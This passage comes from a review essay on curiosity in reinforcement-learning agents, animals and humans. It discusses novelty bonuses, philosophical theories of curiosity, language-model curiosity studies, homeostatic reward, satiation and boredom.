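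The researchers compared this agent with one that had both a reward for reaching the goal and a random network distillation bonus. Both explored a four-room maze in which one room added a random number to every observation. After 300,000 steps, the agent with the bonus had visited 91% of the maze's cells, counting different random numbers as different cells, and the goal-seeking agent had visited 36%. Without the noise, they had visited 82% and 90% respectively. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. It still usually reached the goal, though its success rate fell by about 11% from 90% without the noise, while the goal-seeking agent's fell by about 8% from 98%. The goal-seeking agent behaved as if exploring were only a means to its goal, but the other agent's continued visits to the noisy room look more like a basic attraction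 to novelty.

### People and monkeys

Nagel describes an experiment in which Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people alone for four minutes with a box of pens, supposedly while they waited for another study. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers were a mixture. On average people clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red, so they seem to have accepted pain to settle a trivial question.

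Nagel points out that people feel no constant temptation to flip coins. She suggests that the pens are different because a click reveals a lasting fact, whether this pen gives shocks, and so creates expectations that later clicks could contradict. If she is right, people were attracted by uncertainty that they could reduce by clicking. One could test this by rewiring the yellow pens so that each click gave a shock at random. Nagel's explanation predicts that people would lose interest sooner, once they understood that one click didn't predict the next.

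Nagel also reports work by Maya Wang and Benjamin Hayden in which rhesus monkeys gave up some juice, apparently to learn the results of random gambles, although the information had no clear use. The amount they gave up was proportional to the information. It was highest when the odds were close to even, where a result carries about 1 bit, compared with about 0.5 bits at odds of nine to one. A bonus for prediction error would produce the same pattern. But a monkey may care about a gamble for other reasons, which do not apply to a random pixel.

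Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built something close to a noisy television for people. Participants saw a picture with three buttons beneath it, and each button led to another picture. They had to reach a goal picture five times, and could choose any of three, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One picture along the way had a button that led to a random picture from a set of 50. Within the set, two buttons led to another random picture from it and the third always led back out. The researchers arranged the probabilities so that everyone would reach the same goal every time, but its value varied from person to person.

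The 57 people in the analysis spent more time among the random pictures as their first search went on. Those whose goal was worth only 2 francs kept returning to the random pictures in later rounds, with no sign of losing interest. This was partly sensible, since they knew better goals existed. But some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random part, although they had nothing more to gain. They probably weren't just lost, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the entire route to the goal. The researchers fitted several models to people's choices. A model based on novelty-seeking did best, followed by one based on seeking information gain. By the last round, the novelty model predicted over 60% of choices, compared with a third for guessing. The researchers warn that the model has about 30 parameters and may summarize people's behaviour without describing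 how they think.

Other experiments suggest that learning progress guides curiosity. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between sequences of events that were noisy but learnable. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites a review concluding that how fast uncertainty falls motivates people more than uncertainty itself. Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *Novelty is not surprise* suggests that looking for unvisited places is a natural way to find a hidden reward, whereas people asked to draw an accurate map might seek out uncertainty.

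Modirshanechi and colleagues add that their participants pressed buttons and saw varied pictures, which is more like changing channels or scrolling through videos on a phone than passively watching static. To a human viewer, one screen of static looks like the next, so static becomes familiar within seconds, while 50 distinct pictures take much longer. People's indifference to static is therefore weak evidence that they want knowledge, because a pure novelty seeker with human eyesight would also find it boring.

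## Curiosity as an attitude to questions

People are usually curious about a particular question, such as who won last night's game or why dogs bark, and their curiosity ends when they learn the answer. A bonus is a single number whose formula contains no question, and no particular answer stops the reward. Whether an agent with a bonus can still be curious depends on what curiosity is, and some philosophers deny that it is a desire.

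### A desire to come to know

The traditional view is that curiosity is a desire to know. Psychologists still define it in much the same way, as Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) do in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*. Haziza (2022) defends the view in *Curious to Know*, arguing that curiosity is a desire because it moves people to act, varies in strength, and can end in frustration or satisfaction. Haziza also argues that only knowledge satisfies it. Someone who says "I know who won, but I'm curious who won" sounds incoherent. But someone who infers from the odds that her lottery ticket lost can still be curious whether it did, even though her belief is justified and may be true.

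Three kinds of case challenge the simple version of the view. A man who urgently needs his medicine wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, but he isn't curious about it. Haziza concludes that curiosity must be a desire for knowledge for its own sake. People can also want to keep knowledge they already have without being curious about it, so the desire must be to come to know. Finally, Jane Friedman describes someone who is very curious about what is in a box but says she doesn't want to know, because she has learned that finding out will kill her at once. Haziza replies that this person does want to know but has a stronger desire to live, much as a dieter can want chocolate and refuse it. On the refined view, being curious about a question is having an intrinsic desire to come to know its answer, though other desires may outweigh it.

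Haziza also looks at what people mean when they say they are curious *to do* something. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting. After seeing it, she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she is curious to see it again only if she wants to learn something more from it. "I'm curious to go to sleep" sounds odd until the speaker explains that every night brings a strange new experience. People can be curious to find out an answer, but not to guess it or to be sure of it. These examples are good evidence about the word "curious" but weaker evidence about the state of mind, which may differ from the way people describe it.

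### The argument from animals

A desire to know something is a desire about one's own mind. Friedman and Peter Carruthers think an animal can be curious without having such a desire. On their view, which Haziza calls interrogativism, curiosity is an attitude to a question rather than a desire to know the answer. In Carruthers's example, a lost bee flies in loops because it is in a motivating state whose content is *where the hive is*. The bee has to represent places where the hive might be, but not its own ignorance.

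Dennis Whitcomb takes an intermediate position. He agrees with Haziza that curiosity is a desire and that only knowledge satisfies it, but he thinks the desire is directed at the question itself. Haziza objects that wanting to know what Bob is doing is different from wanting to see what he is doing, yet if the content of each desire is just the question, the two desires have the same content. Whitcomb could answer that two desires can share a content and still differ in what satisfies them, but he would then have to give up the usual way of telling desires apart.

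The main argument for interrogativism is that many animals are curious, but most cannot represent their own knowledge, which a desire to know requires. Haziza doubts that anyone can show that these animals are curious without undermining the claim that they cannot represent their knowledge. People call cats curious, but they say just as readily that a cat wants to see what is outside, and seeing is also a state of the cat's mind. Carruthers's behavioural evidence for curiosity is that animals approach unfamiliar things, sniff them and walk around them, but we would say of a human who did this that she wanted to know what the thing was. Carruthers also accepts that curious animals can monitor what they know and respond to ignorance. Haziza thinks this is enough for them to represent their knowledge, because an agent can have mental states about something, whatever concepts it lacks, if it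 can reliably detect whether that thing is the case and, when it is not, act in a way that brings it about.

This standard is low, since even a thermostat detects whether a room is warm and acts to warm it. Haziza applies the standard only to agents, which may exclude thermostats, but some fairly simple programs would still meet it. An interrogativist can fairly ask why detecting ignorance should count as representing knowledge when detecting cold does not count as representing comfort.

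### Signals of ignorance

Interrogativism has a related difficulty explaining what starts a bee's curiosity. The obvious candidate is the bee's ignorance, but if the bee must first recognize that it is ignorant, it needs the self-knowledge that the theory was supposed to do without.

Carruthers first answered that an animal's ignorance can cause a state without the animal representing that ignorance. Fear makes an animal run, which usually makes it safe, but the animal need not represent safety. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates how this might work in the brain. A chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader. Two groups of neurons, one for each possible winner, inhibit each other, and neither becomes active enough to produce a prediction. This deadlock makes her look up and watch.

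In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers concedes that the desire-to-know view is partly right. Nagel explains that an animal can't learn which ways of investigating work unless success brings a reward, so its brain has to register that it has learned something. Carruthers now thinks that animals have signals meaning "not known" and "learning is happening", and he calls this "model-free metacognition" because it requires no model of the mind. In his example, a cat meets a mechanical toy that is a little like a mouse, which the cat would stalk, and a little like a ball, which it would pat. The less the cat recognizes the toy, the more strongly another group of neurons fires, and these neurons make the cat investigate. Because they guide behaviour by responding to ignorance, they come to represent ignorance.

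Nagel objects that this makes curiosity too passive. Hungry rats search fresh bedding before they eat, even if nothing in it has violated a prediction. Curiosity about what is in a sealed envelope grows over several days, although the envelope looks the same. Carruthers might reply that thinking about the envelope sets off the signal again, but the rats are harder for him to explain. Carruthers also says that ignorance leads to curiosity only when it bears on the creature's lasting interests or values, but Nagel doubts that the people who clicked pens at the risk of a shock had any special interest in pens.

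She also notices that Carruthers sometimes describes the goal of curiosity as knowledge and sometimes as belief. If the reward comes from ending hesitation, a false belief would bring it just as well as a true one, and an animal that became bolder without becoming more accurate might be worse off. This is a serious problem for an account of what curiosity is for, but less so for an account of how it works, because a mechanism can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

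*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts that curiosity involves signals of ignorance but denies that it is an attitude to questions. Curiosity fades by degrees, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. If a young rat in a maze had an attitude to the question of what is nearby, the first corner it saw would answer the question, but the rat goes on exploring. It is also unclear how a question could seem good or bad, which would be necessary for an animal to weigh its curiosity about a bear against its fear. On the motoric theory, signals of ignorance directly produce urges to approach, sniff or look. The animal's brain predicts the results of these movements, and the predicted results seem attractive, either innately or because similar movements have led to learning. A reduction in the signal of ignorance is then rewarding.

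The theory explains curiosity in rats and infants better than it does in cosmologists. It explains how people might pick up the habit of asking about the origin of the universe, since asking questions has led to learning before, but it explains less clearly why only some answers would satisfy them.

### The bookshop and the soup

Research on machine curiosity has mostly ignored particular questions. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) review the human and animal literature on specific curiosity, which the psychologist George Loewenstein described as the desire for a particular piece of information. They pick out five properties:

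1. The learner acts to find the particular thing it does not know.
2. The curiosity stops once the learner finds it.
3. The learner seeks out situations that will make it curious, as people do when they buy detective novels.
4. The curiosity also ends if something distracts the learner.
5. Over time, curiosity builds on what the learner already knows and values.

Ady and colleagues borrow an example from a G. K. Chesterton story, in which a room is perfectly neat except for a splash of dark fluid on the wallpaper. The reader can think about how the fluid got there without knowing the answer. They describe this kind of idea as a known unknown, and the philosopher Ilhan Inan calls it an inostensible concept. On the next page, a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall. Because the answer is in a different passage from the question, a curious reader reads on instead of staying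 on the first passage, and has no reason to reread the second once it has answered the question.

Some of these properties have experimental support. When researchers put up a trivia question beside a lift and announced that the answer was in the stairwell, more people took the stairs. In another experiment, people who had failed to solve a puzzle would do extra work for the solution if it was offered immediately, but were less likely to if it was offered 24 hours later.

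An ordinary bonus instead rewards the agent for reaching a certain state, which encourages it to return to that state or similar ones. It also can't reward the agent for a new state until the agent has reached it, when the state is no longer new. Ady and colleagues accept that repeated visits can be useful, for instance to check whether a floorboard creaks when someone steps on it. But a person who steps on the board again wants to find out whether her weight causes the noise, and each step changes what she knows, even though the board and the room stay the same.

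In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) built an agent with the first three properties. It lives in a grid of 11 by 11 squares and can move sideways, upwards or diagonally upwards. If it moves off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The grid contains no reward. The centre square makes the agent curious: whenever the agent enters it, the program picks one of nine squares near the top as a target. A temporary value function then leads the agent straight to the target and vanishes when it arrives. At other times the agent mostly follows a second, lasting value function V, which it learns from the error

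δ = R + γ·V(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)]

Here x is the square the agent is leaving, x′ is the next one, and R is the reward, which is always zero. The temporary value V_curious is zero at the target and negative elsewhere. Subtracting a negative number raises δ, so while the agent is curious it comes to value the squares it passes through. Every search starts at the centre, but the targets and routes vary, so the centre gains the most value.

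Averaged over 30 runs, the centre had the highest lasting value after 5,000 steps, and value increased along a trail leading to it. The targets had gained little value. The agent also took increasingly direct routes to the centre. Ady and colleagues compare the agent to a reader who returns to a favourite bookshop but doesn't buy the same book twice.

The comparison is generous, because the agent learns no fact when it reaches the target. Ady and colleagues also wrote by hand the part of the program that decides when the agent is curious and what will satisfy it. They acknowledge that they left open how an agent could notice a gap in its knowledge and work out what would fill it. Their experiment still shows that an agent can have a lasting preference for places that make it curious without a lasting preference for the answers.

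### Three candidates for curiosity

The theories can be compared on three agents. The first, like Pathak's, receives a bonus for prediction error. It has no single question, but it could still be curious on Haziza's view, because he thinks being curious about dogs is just wanting to know something about dogs. The greater obstacle is that knowledge does not satisfy the agent. Bhaskara and Wang's version abandoned pictures it could learn for pictures it could not. Interrogativists should also deny that the agent is curious, because they take a question to pick out a set of possible answers, and Pathak's forward model produces only one prediction at a time.

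This agent comes closer to counting as curious on the motoric theory, because prediction error is much like a signal of ignorance and the theory doesn't require questions. But on that theory the animal's reward comes from reducing its ignorance, whereas this agent's comes from the ignorance itself. An agent with a bonus for learning progress fits the theory better. Nagel goes further than any of these theories and describes agents with a reward for surprise as curious, though she allows sceptics to treat them as mere models of curiosity. In Ady and colleagues' terms, Pathak's agent is more like someone who enjoys mysteries than someone who wants to solve one.

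Now suppose an agent chooses experiments to decide whether the colours of the flashing lamp alternate or depend on a coin toss. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the last flash was red. If it watches the next flash, it can expect to gain 0.31 bits of information about which hypothesis is true. If it opens the casing and looks at the mechanism, it will gain the full 1 bit. Tossing an ordinary coin would give it 1 bit of prediction error but no information about the lamp. So it opens the casing, and then stops because no further experiment would give it more information.

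Interrogativists have good reason to call this agent curious, because it represents a set of possible answers that determines what it does, and its motivation ends when only one answer is left. The desire-to-know view also fits the agent surprisingly well. To calculate the expected gain, the program has to work out what its own beliefs would be after each possible result. This takes only a few lines of arithmetic, although representing one's own beliefs may be beyond a bee. The agent can also count as curious on the motoric theory, since the expected gain is what makes opening the casing attractive.

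Haziza could raise two doubts about whether the agent is curious. First, it seeks certainty, which a run of misleading flashes could also provide, and he argues that nobody is curious merely to be sure. Second, to be curious, the agent must want the answer for its own sake. A medical program that orders tests only to choose a treatment does not, and neither does the man who needs the pharmacy.

The third agent is an imaginary household robot that seeks one missing fact. Its records have a blank entry for the contents of a locked cupboard. It searches for the key, opens the cupboard, fills in the blank and stops investigating the cupboard. If it does this for no further purpose, both Haziza and the interrogativists have reason to call it curious, because the blank entry stands for something it doesn't know and guides the search. On the motoric theory, it is curious if the blank also makes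 searching attractive and filling the blank is rewarding. Ady and colleagues' agent moves in much the same way but has no blank to fill, so none of the three theories clearly applies to it.

This may make it too easy to count as curious. An online form that can't be submitted until every box is filled also has blanks and a way of getting people to fill them. But the form does not learn from the effects of what it does, so it isn't an agent by Butlin's standard. The robot may not be one either, if an engineer simply programmed it to fill blanks.

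### Can the world model supply the question?

A defender of bonuses could reply that the world model contains the question and the bonus supplies only the motivation. Likewise, the bodily signal behind hunger makes a person want to eat without specifying bread, and what she knows about her kitchen directs her to the bread. A world model might represent several things that could be behind a door, and the bonus might make the agent care which of them is there. This fits Whitcomb's view particularly well, because he combines a desire with a question.

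The reply works only if the two parts are connected. Someone can believe that Paris is in France and want a cup of tea without wanting anything to do with Paris. The connection is clear in an agent that plans for information gain, because it uses the possibilities in its world model to evaluate each action. A model-free policy selects actions without using the world model. If an experimenter changed only the world model, so that it predicted with certainty what was behind one door, only the planner would immediately stop favoring that door.

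*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects more generally that, even if we can read a question into an animal's exploration, the question is "a mere gloss" on the attractive movements and rewarding results that explain the exploration. This does not seem true of the agent with the lamp, though it may be true of a rat in a maze. Suppose we replace the agent's two hypotheses with two others, that the bulb has a hot filament and that it does not, again at 50% each. The agent is as uncertain as before and is looking at the same lamp, but now it feels the bulb instead of opening the casing. Its behaviour differs because it is trying to answer a different question.

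### Can language models wonder?

Language models can put questions into words, which none of the agents above can do. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that models asked in four collections of conversations. Only 17% to 28% were "curiosity-oriented", the paper's term for questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. Users tended to give more exploratory replies to these questions. An earlier study, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* by Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), found that models' expressions of curiosity resembled those of people in Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. Both studies define curiosity by what a model writes, so they do not show whether the model wants an answer.

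In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a standard questionnaire on which people rate their own curiosity. All nine rated their enjoyment of learning new things at least as highly as people do on average, but scored lower than people on thrill-seeking. Three behavioural tests gave broadly similar results. In one, a model filled in the missing letters of a word and could then ask to see the answer. In another, it imagined itself in a submarine and chose between a window with a known fish and one with an unpredictable fish. In the third, it chatted with a stranger, played by another model, and the researchers counted its questions.

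Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models have no intrinsic trait of curiosity. The models' answers to related items on the questionnaire were often inconsistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, people scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on the various parts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Telling one model that it was a curious student, or a human without emotions, changed its ratings substantially. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Wang and colleagues had concluded that models have the potential for curiosity similar to that of humans. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

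Inconsistent ratings are evidence against a stable personality trait, but weaker evidence against specific curiosity, which is temporary. The game with missing letters is more relevant because it offers the model the answer to a particular question. But the model gives up nothing by asking for the answer, and it may ask only because people in its training data usually would.

The researchers also trained models to question themselves while reasoning. GPT-4o added questions such as "what if" and "why" to worked solutions, and smaller models learned from the results. On a test of piecing together hidden evidence, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 64.0% of the time after this training, compared with 54.5% after training on the ordinary solutions. Its reasoning was also about a quarter longer, which may account for part of the gain. Further training then rewarded the models only for correct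 answers in the right format. It therefore encouraged them to ask questions as a means to correct answers. On Haziza's view, asking questions for that purpose is not curiosity, and the same is true of the man who needs the pharmacy.

A model that asks itself questions might be wondering even if it does not much care about the answers. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* discusses a case from the philosopher Daniel Drucker, in which someone who has mislaid their phone passes the time by wondering whether the word "power" is Germanic or Romance in origin. The person does not much care about the answer, but they compare the word with others and weigh the evidence, which suggests at least a desire to understand the question better. The model goes through similar steps. To find out whether it has a similar desire, researchers could let it give up some reward to pursue a question that has no bearing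 on its score, and see whether it stops once it has the answer.

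## Satiation, habituation and boredom

People can lose interest in something by finding the answer to a question, but also through satiation, habituation or boredom. In satiation, a need has been met, as when a man who has eaten a large bowl of soup doesn't want another. In habituation, a repeated stimulus loses its effect without meeting any need, as when a woman who moves into a flat beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains. Boredom is the sense that the present activity isn't worth continuing, as when a student puts down a dull book because almost anything else seems a better use of her evening.

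Interest also returns in different ways. Hunger comes back as the body uses up energy. A habituated response usually recovers after a break, so the trains may wake the woman again when she returns from a month away. Boredom need not depend on time, so the student may pick the book up again after five minutes if the internet goes down.

### Hunger as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model hunger and thirst as sources of reward. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, and the drive measures how far the body is from it. For one quantity with level h and set point h*, a simple version is

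D(h) = (h* − h)²

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point is 10 and a snack supplies two units of food. At level 4, the snack reduces the drive from 36 to 16, so it is worth 20. At level 8, it reduces the drive from 4 to 0 and is worth 4. At level 10, it overshoots the set point, raising the drive from 0 to 4, and is worth −4.

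An agent with this reward can't gain by starving itself so that it can enjoy eating later. It loses 4 units of reward when it drops from 10 to 8, and the snack that restores its level gives back 4 a step later, when they are worth slightly less because of discounting. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also keeps the body as close as possible to its set points over time.

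Keramati and Gutkin's general formula lets one need make another less pressing. Their example is that people don't play chess on an empty stomach. One version of the formula raises each distance to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. An animal that lacks only food gets the same rewards as before. But if it is also six units short of water, the snack at level 4 is worth about 11.5 instead of 20.

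Keramati and Gutkin also discuss an experiment that separates satiation from habituation. Thirsty animals pecked a key for water, some of which went into the mouth and some straight into the stomach through a tube. The animals stopped after the same total amount, however much of it they had tasted. If they had stopped because they had grown used to the taste, those that tasted less should have continued for longer. Yet animals that received all their water through the tube never learned to peck for it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will reduce thirst, and rewards the animal according to that estimate.

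### What a count bonus lacks

A count bonus also shrinks with repeated visits, so that the bonus for the hundredth visit to a state is a tenth of the bonus for the first. But if the agent then stays away for a million steps, the bonus for its next visit is still about a tenth. Shutting the agent in an empty cupboard for a year would not raise the bonus for any other place. A large meal makes most food less attractive for a while, whereas an agent that has just entered 99 new rooms gets the full bonus for the next new room.

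Unlike hunger, the count bonus has no deficit (the agent keeps no record of being short of novelty), no set point (no amount of novelty is enough) and no renewal (nothing restores a bonus that the agent has used up). It behaves more like habituation, but without the recovery. A bonus computed by a neural network may partly recover by accident if the network forgets old pictures.

Hunger also affects behaviour more directly. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them without first depriving them of food, they immediately ran more slowly, without having to find out that food had become less rewarding. A model-free agent with a count bonus generally has to learn that a place has become less rewarding by going back and receiving less than it expected.

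### Rats, octopuses and monkeys

Nagel describes several experiments that bear on whether animal curiosity works like hunger. In 1925, John Dashiell reported that rats returning to their cages after 24 hours without food would explore fresh bedding before eating the food there. This is the reverse of the remark about chess, but it doesn't contradict the model. The model implies that hunger makes exploring less rewarding, but fresh bedding might still be worth delaying a meal by a few minutes.

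Michael Kuba and colleagues gave octopuses shellfish and plastic toys of a similar size. The octopuses were more likely to handle the food when hungry, but they handled the toys equally often whether hungry or full, which suggests that they had not mistaken the toys for prey. In a related study, most of the octopuses went on to play with the toys, for example by towing them across the surface of the water. Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that they had to work in the right order. The monkeys kept at it until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that it held no food.

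These experiments are good evidence that curiosity does not derive from hunger. They don't show whether curiosity grows when an animal is deprived of novelty, because the experimenters varied how much the animals had eaten but not their recent exposure to new things. A better test would compare the curiosity of an octopus kept in a bare tank for a month with that of an octopus given a new toy every day. Nagel calls curiosity an appetite for surprise, and if an appetite has to grow with deprivation, this comparison would test that description.

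Harlow and his colleagues explained the monkeys' persistence by proposing a drive to manipulate things. As Barto recounts, the psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that such drives are too unlike hunger to deserve the name, because they correspond to no bodily need and fade gradually instead of ending in an act like eating. White's most serious objection is that if reward comes from reducing a drive, and a weaker drive to explore amounts to boredom, then boredom should be rewarding.

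Another experiment that Barto describes suggests that any set point for curiosity would have to move. William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-of-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which looked much the same as a rat ran past, and the other had vertical stripes, which made a changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop often switched to the more complex one, but rats rarely switched the other way. Dember proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that experience raises the level they are used to. A model of hunger can also have a moving set point, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, but years of eating don't usually make people need larger and larger meals.

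George Loewenstein's information-gap theory identifies a different kind of deficit, a gap that people notice in their own knowledge. According to Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, Loewenstein holds that noticing the gap makes people curious, and that curiosity works like hunger in that a little information increases it and enough satisfies it. In a study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't confident, and least curious when they had no idea or were almost certain.

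This answers White's objection, because closing the gap is what is rewarding. But the gap differs from an empty stomach. A person who has eaten nothing gets hungry whether or not she thinks about food, but she may not be curious about a subject she knows nothing about. The gap also stays closed unless she forgets the answer, so any further curiosity requires another question.

### Abandoned frontiers

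The lack of renewal may also make agents worse explorers. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls intrinsic reward "a consumable resource" and describes an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, using up the bonuses there. Then some random moves take it into the east maze, where the bonuses are fresh, and it explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the path to it no longer gives any bonus, and the agent has probably forgotten how to get there. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment, which *First return, then explore* (2020) defines as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". They offer it as a hypothesis about why agents with bonuses did badly at Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge.

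Detachment requires forgetting as well as a used-up bonus. Suppose the unexplored part begins 50 steps inside the west maze and entering it would earn a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the entrance to the maze is then worth about 0.6, even if none of the steps in between gives a bonus. A value function that kept this estimate would lead the agent back. But neural networks tend to lose old estimates when they train for a long time on something else. A person who left a maze half explored might also forget the way, but would probably remember that part of it was unexplored.

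Ecoffet and colleagues argue that if bonuses recovered slowly, the agent could repeat the same fruitless cycle forever. Their own program instead uses an archive of the places it has reached to keep track of the fact that there is more to see, without anything like an appetite.

Some bonuses do recover. *Planning, Learning and Acting* (Mahmood, 2020) describes Dyna-Q+, an agent that adds a bonus during planning that grows with the time since it last tried a given action in a given state. This is useful in a world that changes. Nagel makes a similar point about foraging animals, which are more likely to find new food in a place the longer they have been away. However, Dyna-Q+ tracks the time separately for each action in each state, so trying one overdue action doesn't reduce the bonus for the others, and the agent is never satiated.

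Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, restore the bonus at the start of every episode. Their formula is

i(t) = (1/√n)·min{max{α, 1}, 5}

Here n is roughly the number of times the agent has met similar states in the current episode, and α, computed by random network distillation, measures how unfamiliar the state is over the agent's whole life. A corridor that the agent has crossed in thousands of episodes still earns a bonus of about 1 on the first crossing in a new episode, about 0.7 on the second and 0.6 on the third. A room it has never seen in any episode can earn up to 5. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for going back through familiar places, where it may have missed something. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored any points without demonstrations or hand-made features.

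In Never Give Up, the novelty bonus renews because a new game starts, not because the agent has been deprived of novelty. An agent that spent the last game facing a wall and one that visited every room both begin the next game with an empty episodic memory. The renewal is more like forgetting most of the previous day than like getting hungry again.

### An agent with a need for new views

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built an agent with all three of the missing features. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Its need to explore starts each episode at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Each view that is new in that episode reduces the need by 0.1, and the reward is the fall in the square of the need.

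If we ignore the need's growth, the first five new views earn 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. A sixth earns nothing, because the need has reached zero. At the faster of the two growth rates that Metoyer tested, the need takes 16 steps to grow by 0.1.

This appetite made the agent a worse explorer. With an ordinary count bonus that reset in each episode, 17 of 20 agents learned the task. With the need to explore, 11 of 20 learned it when the need grew slowly, and none did when it grew quickly. A plausible reason is that the agent can never receive more relief in an episode than the need it started with, whereas a count bonus keeps rewarding it as long as there are new views to find. This limit is a disadvantage for a designer who wants every corner of a maze explored, but it may benefit an animal that also has to eat and sleep.

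### Boredom

Schmidhuber wrote in 1991 that a controller rewarded for prediction error gets "bored" with situations once its world model can predict them. By the definitions used here, the shrinking reward is closer to habituation. The agent then leaves when another situation offers a greater expected reward, which is more like boredom.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues have proposed that human boredom works in much this way. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) describes boredom, on their view, as a signal to stop what one is doing and put the effort into something more valuable. A task can therefore become boring without changing, if a better alternative becomes available. Similarly, any agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value will leave an activity valued at 0.3 for one valued at 0.5, but not for one valued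 at 0.1.

But people also get bored when they can't leave, as in a waiting room, and they dislike it. An agent with only one available action takes it, and nothing in its comparison of values corresponds to being fed up. A designer could add a signal that measured how poor the best available option was. Without such a signal, the agent has the function that Kurzban attributes to boredom but no separate state of being bored.

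In Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know*, Loewenstein compares boredom to the tingling of a foot one has sat on for too long, since it signals that part of the brain is not being used well. He rejects the idea that boredom is the deficit that curiosity fills, because food or sex can relieve boredom as well as learning can, and people often become curious when they are not bored.

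Yu and colleagues built an agent with two models. One predicts the result of each action, and the other predicts what will happen next without knowing which action the agent will choose. The agent's bonus is how much the second model's learning narrows the gap between the two predictions. They compare the agent to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog learns where the child usually throws, those throws become dull, and the child has to invent new ones. In their tests, agents with this form of boredom learned better world models than other curious agents.

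They liken the fading of interest to satiety, but it is more like habituation with recovery. The second model follows the agent's current habits. If the child made no high throws for a month, the dog would stop expecting them, and they could become interesting again.

### The dark room

A reward for surprise can keep an agent watching a noisy television forever. Theories in which creatures try to minimize surprise, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston's, face the opposite puzzle. A creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen.

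One answer is that surprise includes the state of the creature's own body. Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive in their model can be interpreted as the surprisal of the creature's bodily state. If its food level is normally distributed around 10, the surprisal is the squared distance from 10, up to constants. In a dark room without food, the level might fall from 10 by one unit an hour, so the drive would be 36 after six hours. Staying there would then be much more surprising, in the technical sense, than going to the kitchen to eat.

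This explains why the creature goes out to eat, but not why it doesn't go straight back afterwards. Rats explore mazes even when they have just eaten. A defender could say that rats explore now to avoid surprises later. But then the desire to explore would be derived, which fits poorly with the evidence that it is basic in animals.

According to Nagel, Schmidhuber's answer is that a curious agent is interested in patterns it can still make progress in learning. An agent quickly learns everything about a dark room, and it can never learn to predict static. A bonus for learning progress soon falls to zero in both cases, so the agent doesn't get stuck on either. Friston's theory can't simply adopt this solution, because it would then have to treat learning as something creatures seek for its own sake.

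### Being satisfied and having had enough

None of the three main theories of desire requires a desire to fade once it is satisfied. Satiation is characteristic of appetites, but many other desires lack it. A miser, for example, wants more money however much he has.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, suggest that people acquire set points for such things as financial stability, moral worth and physical health, and try to reduce their distance from them. On this view, the miser may just have a very high set point rather than none. But if the set point is high enough, his behaviour would be practically the same either way. If it were 1,000,000 in the earlier formula, two more units would be worth 3,999,980 at level 4 and 3,999,964 at level 8.

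A weaker requirement is that people can desire only what they lack. Socrates argues for this in Plato's *Symposium*, where he says that a healthy man who wants health really wants to keep it in the future. An agent that wanted new rooms could meet this requirement without having an appetite. It lacks each new room until it enters, and then the room is no longer new. Entering ends its interest in that room but doesn't reduce the reward for entering other new rooms. Such an agent stops exploring because it has run out of new rooms, not because it is sated.

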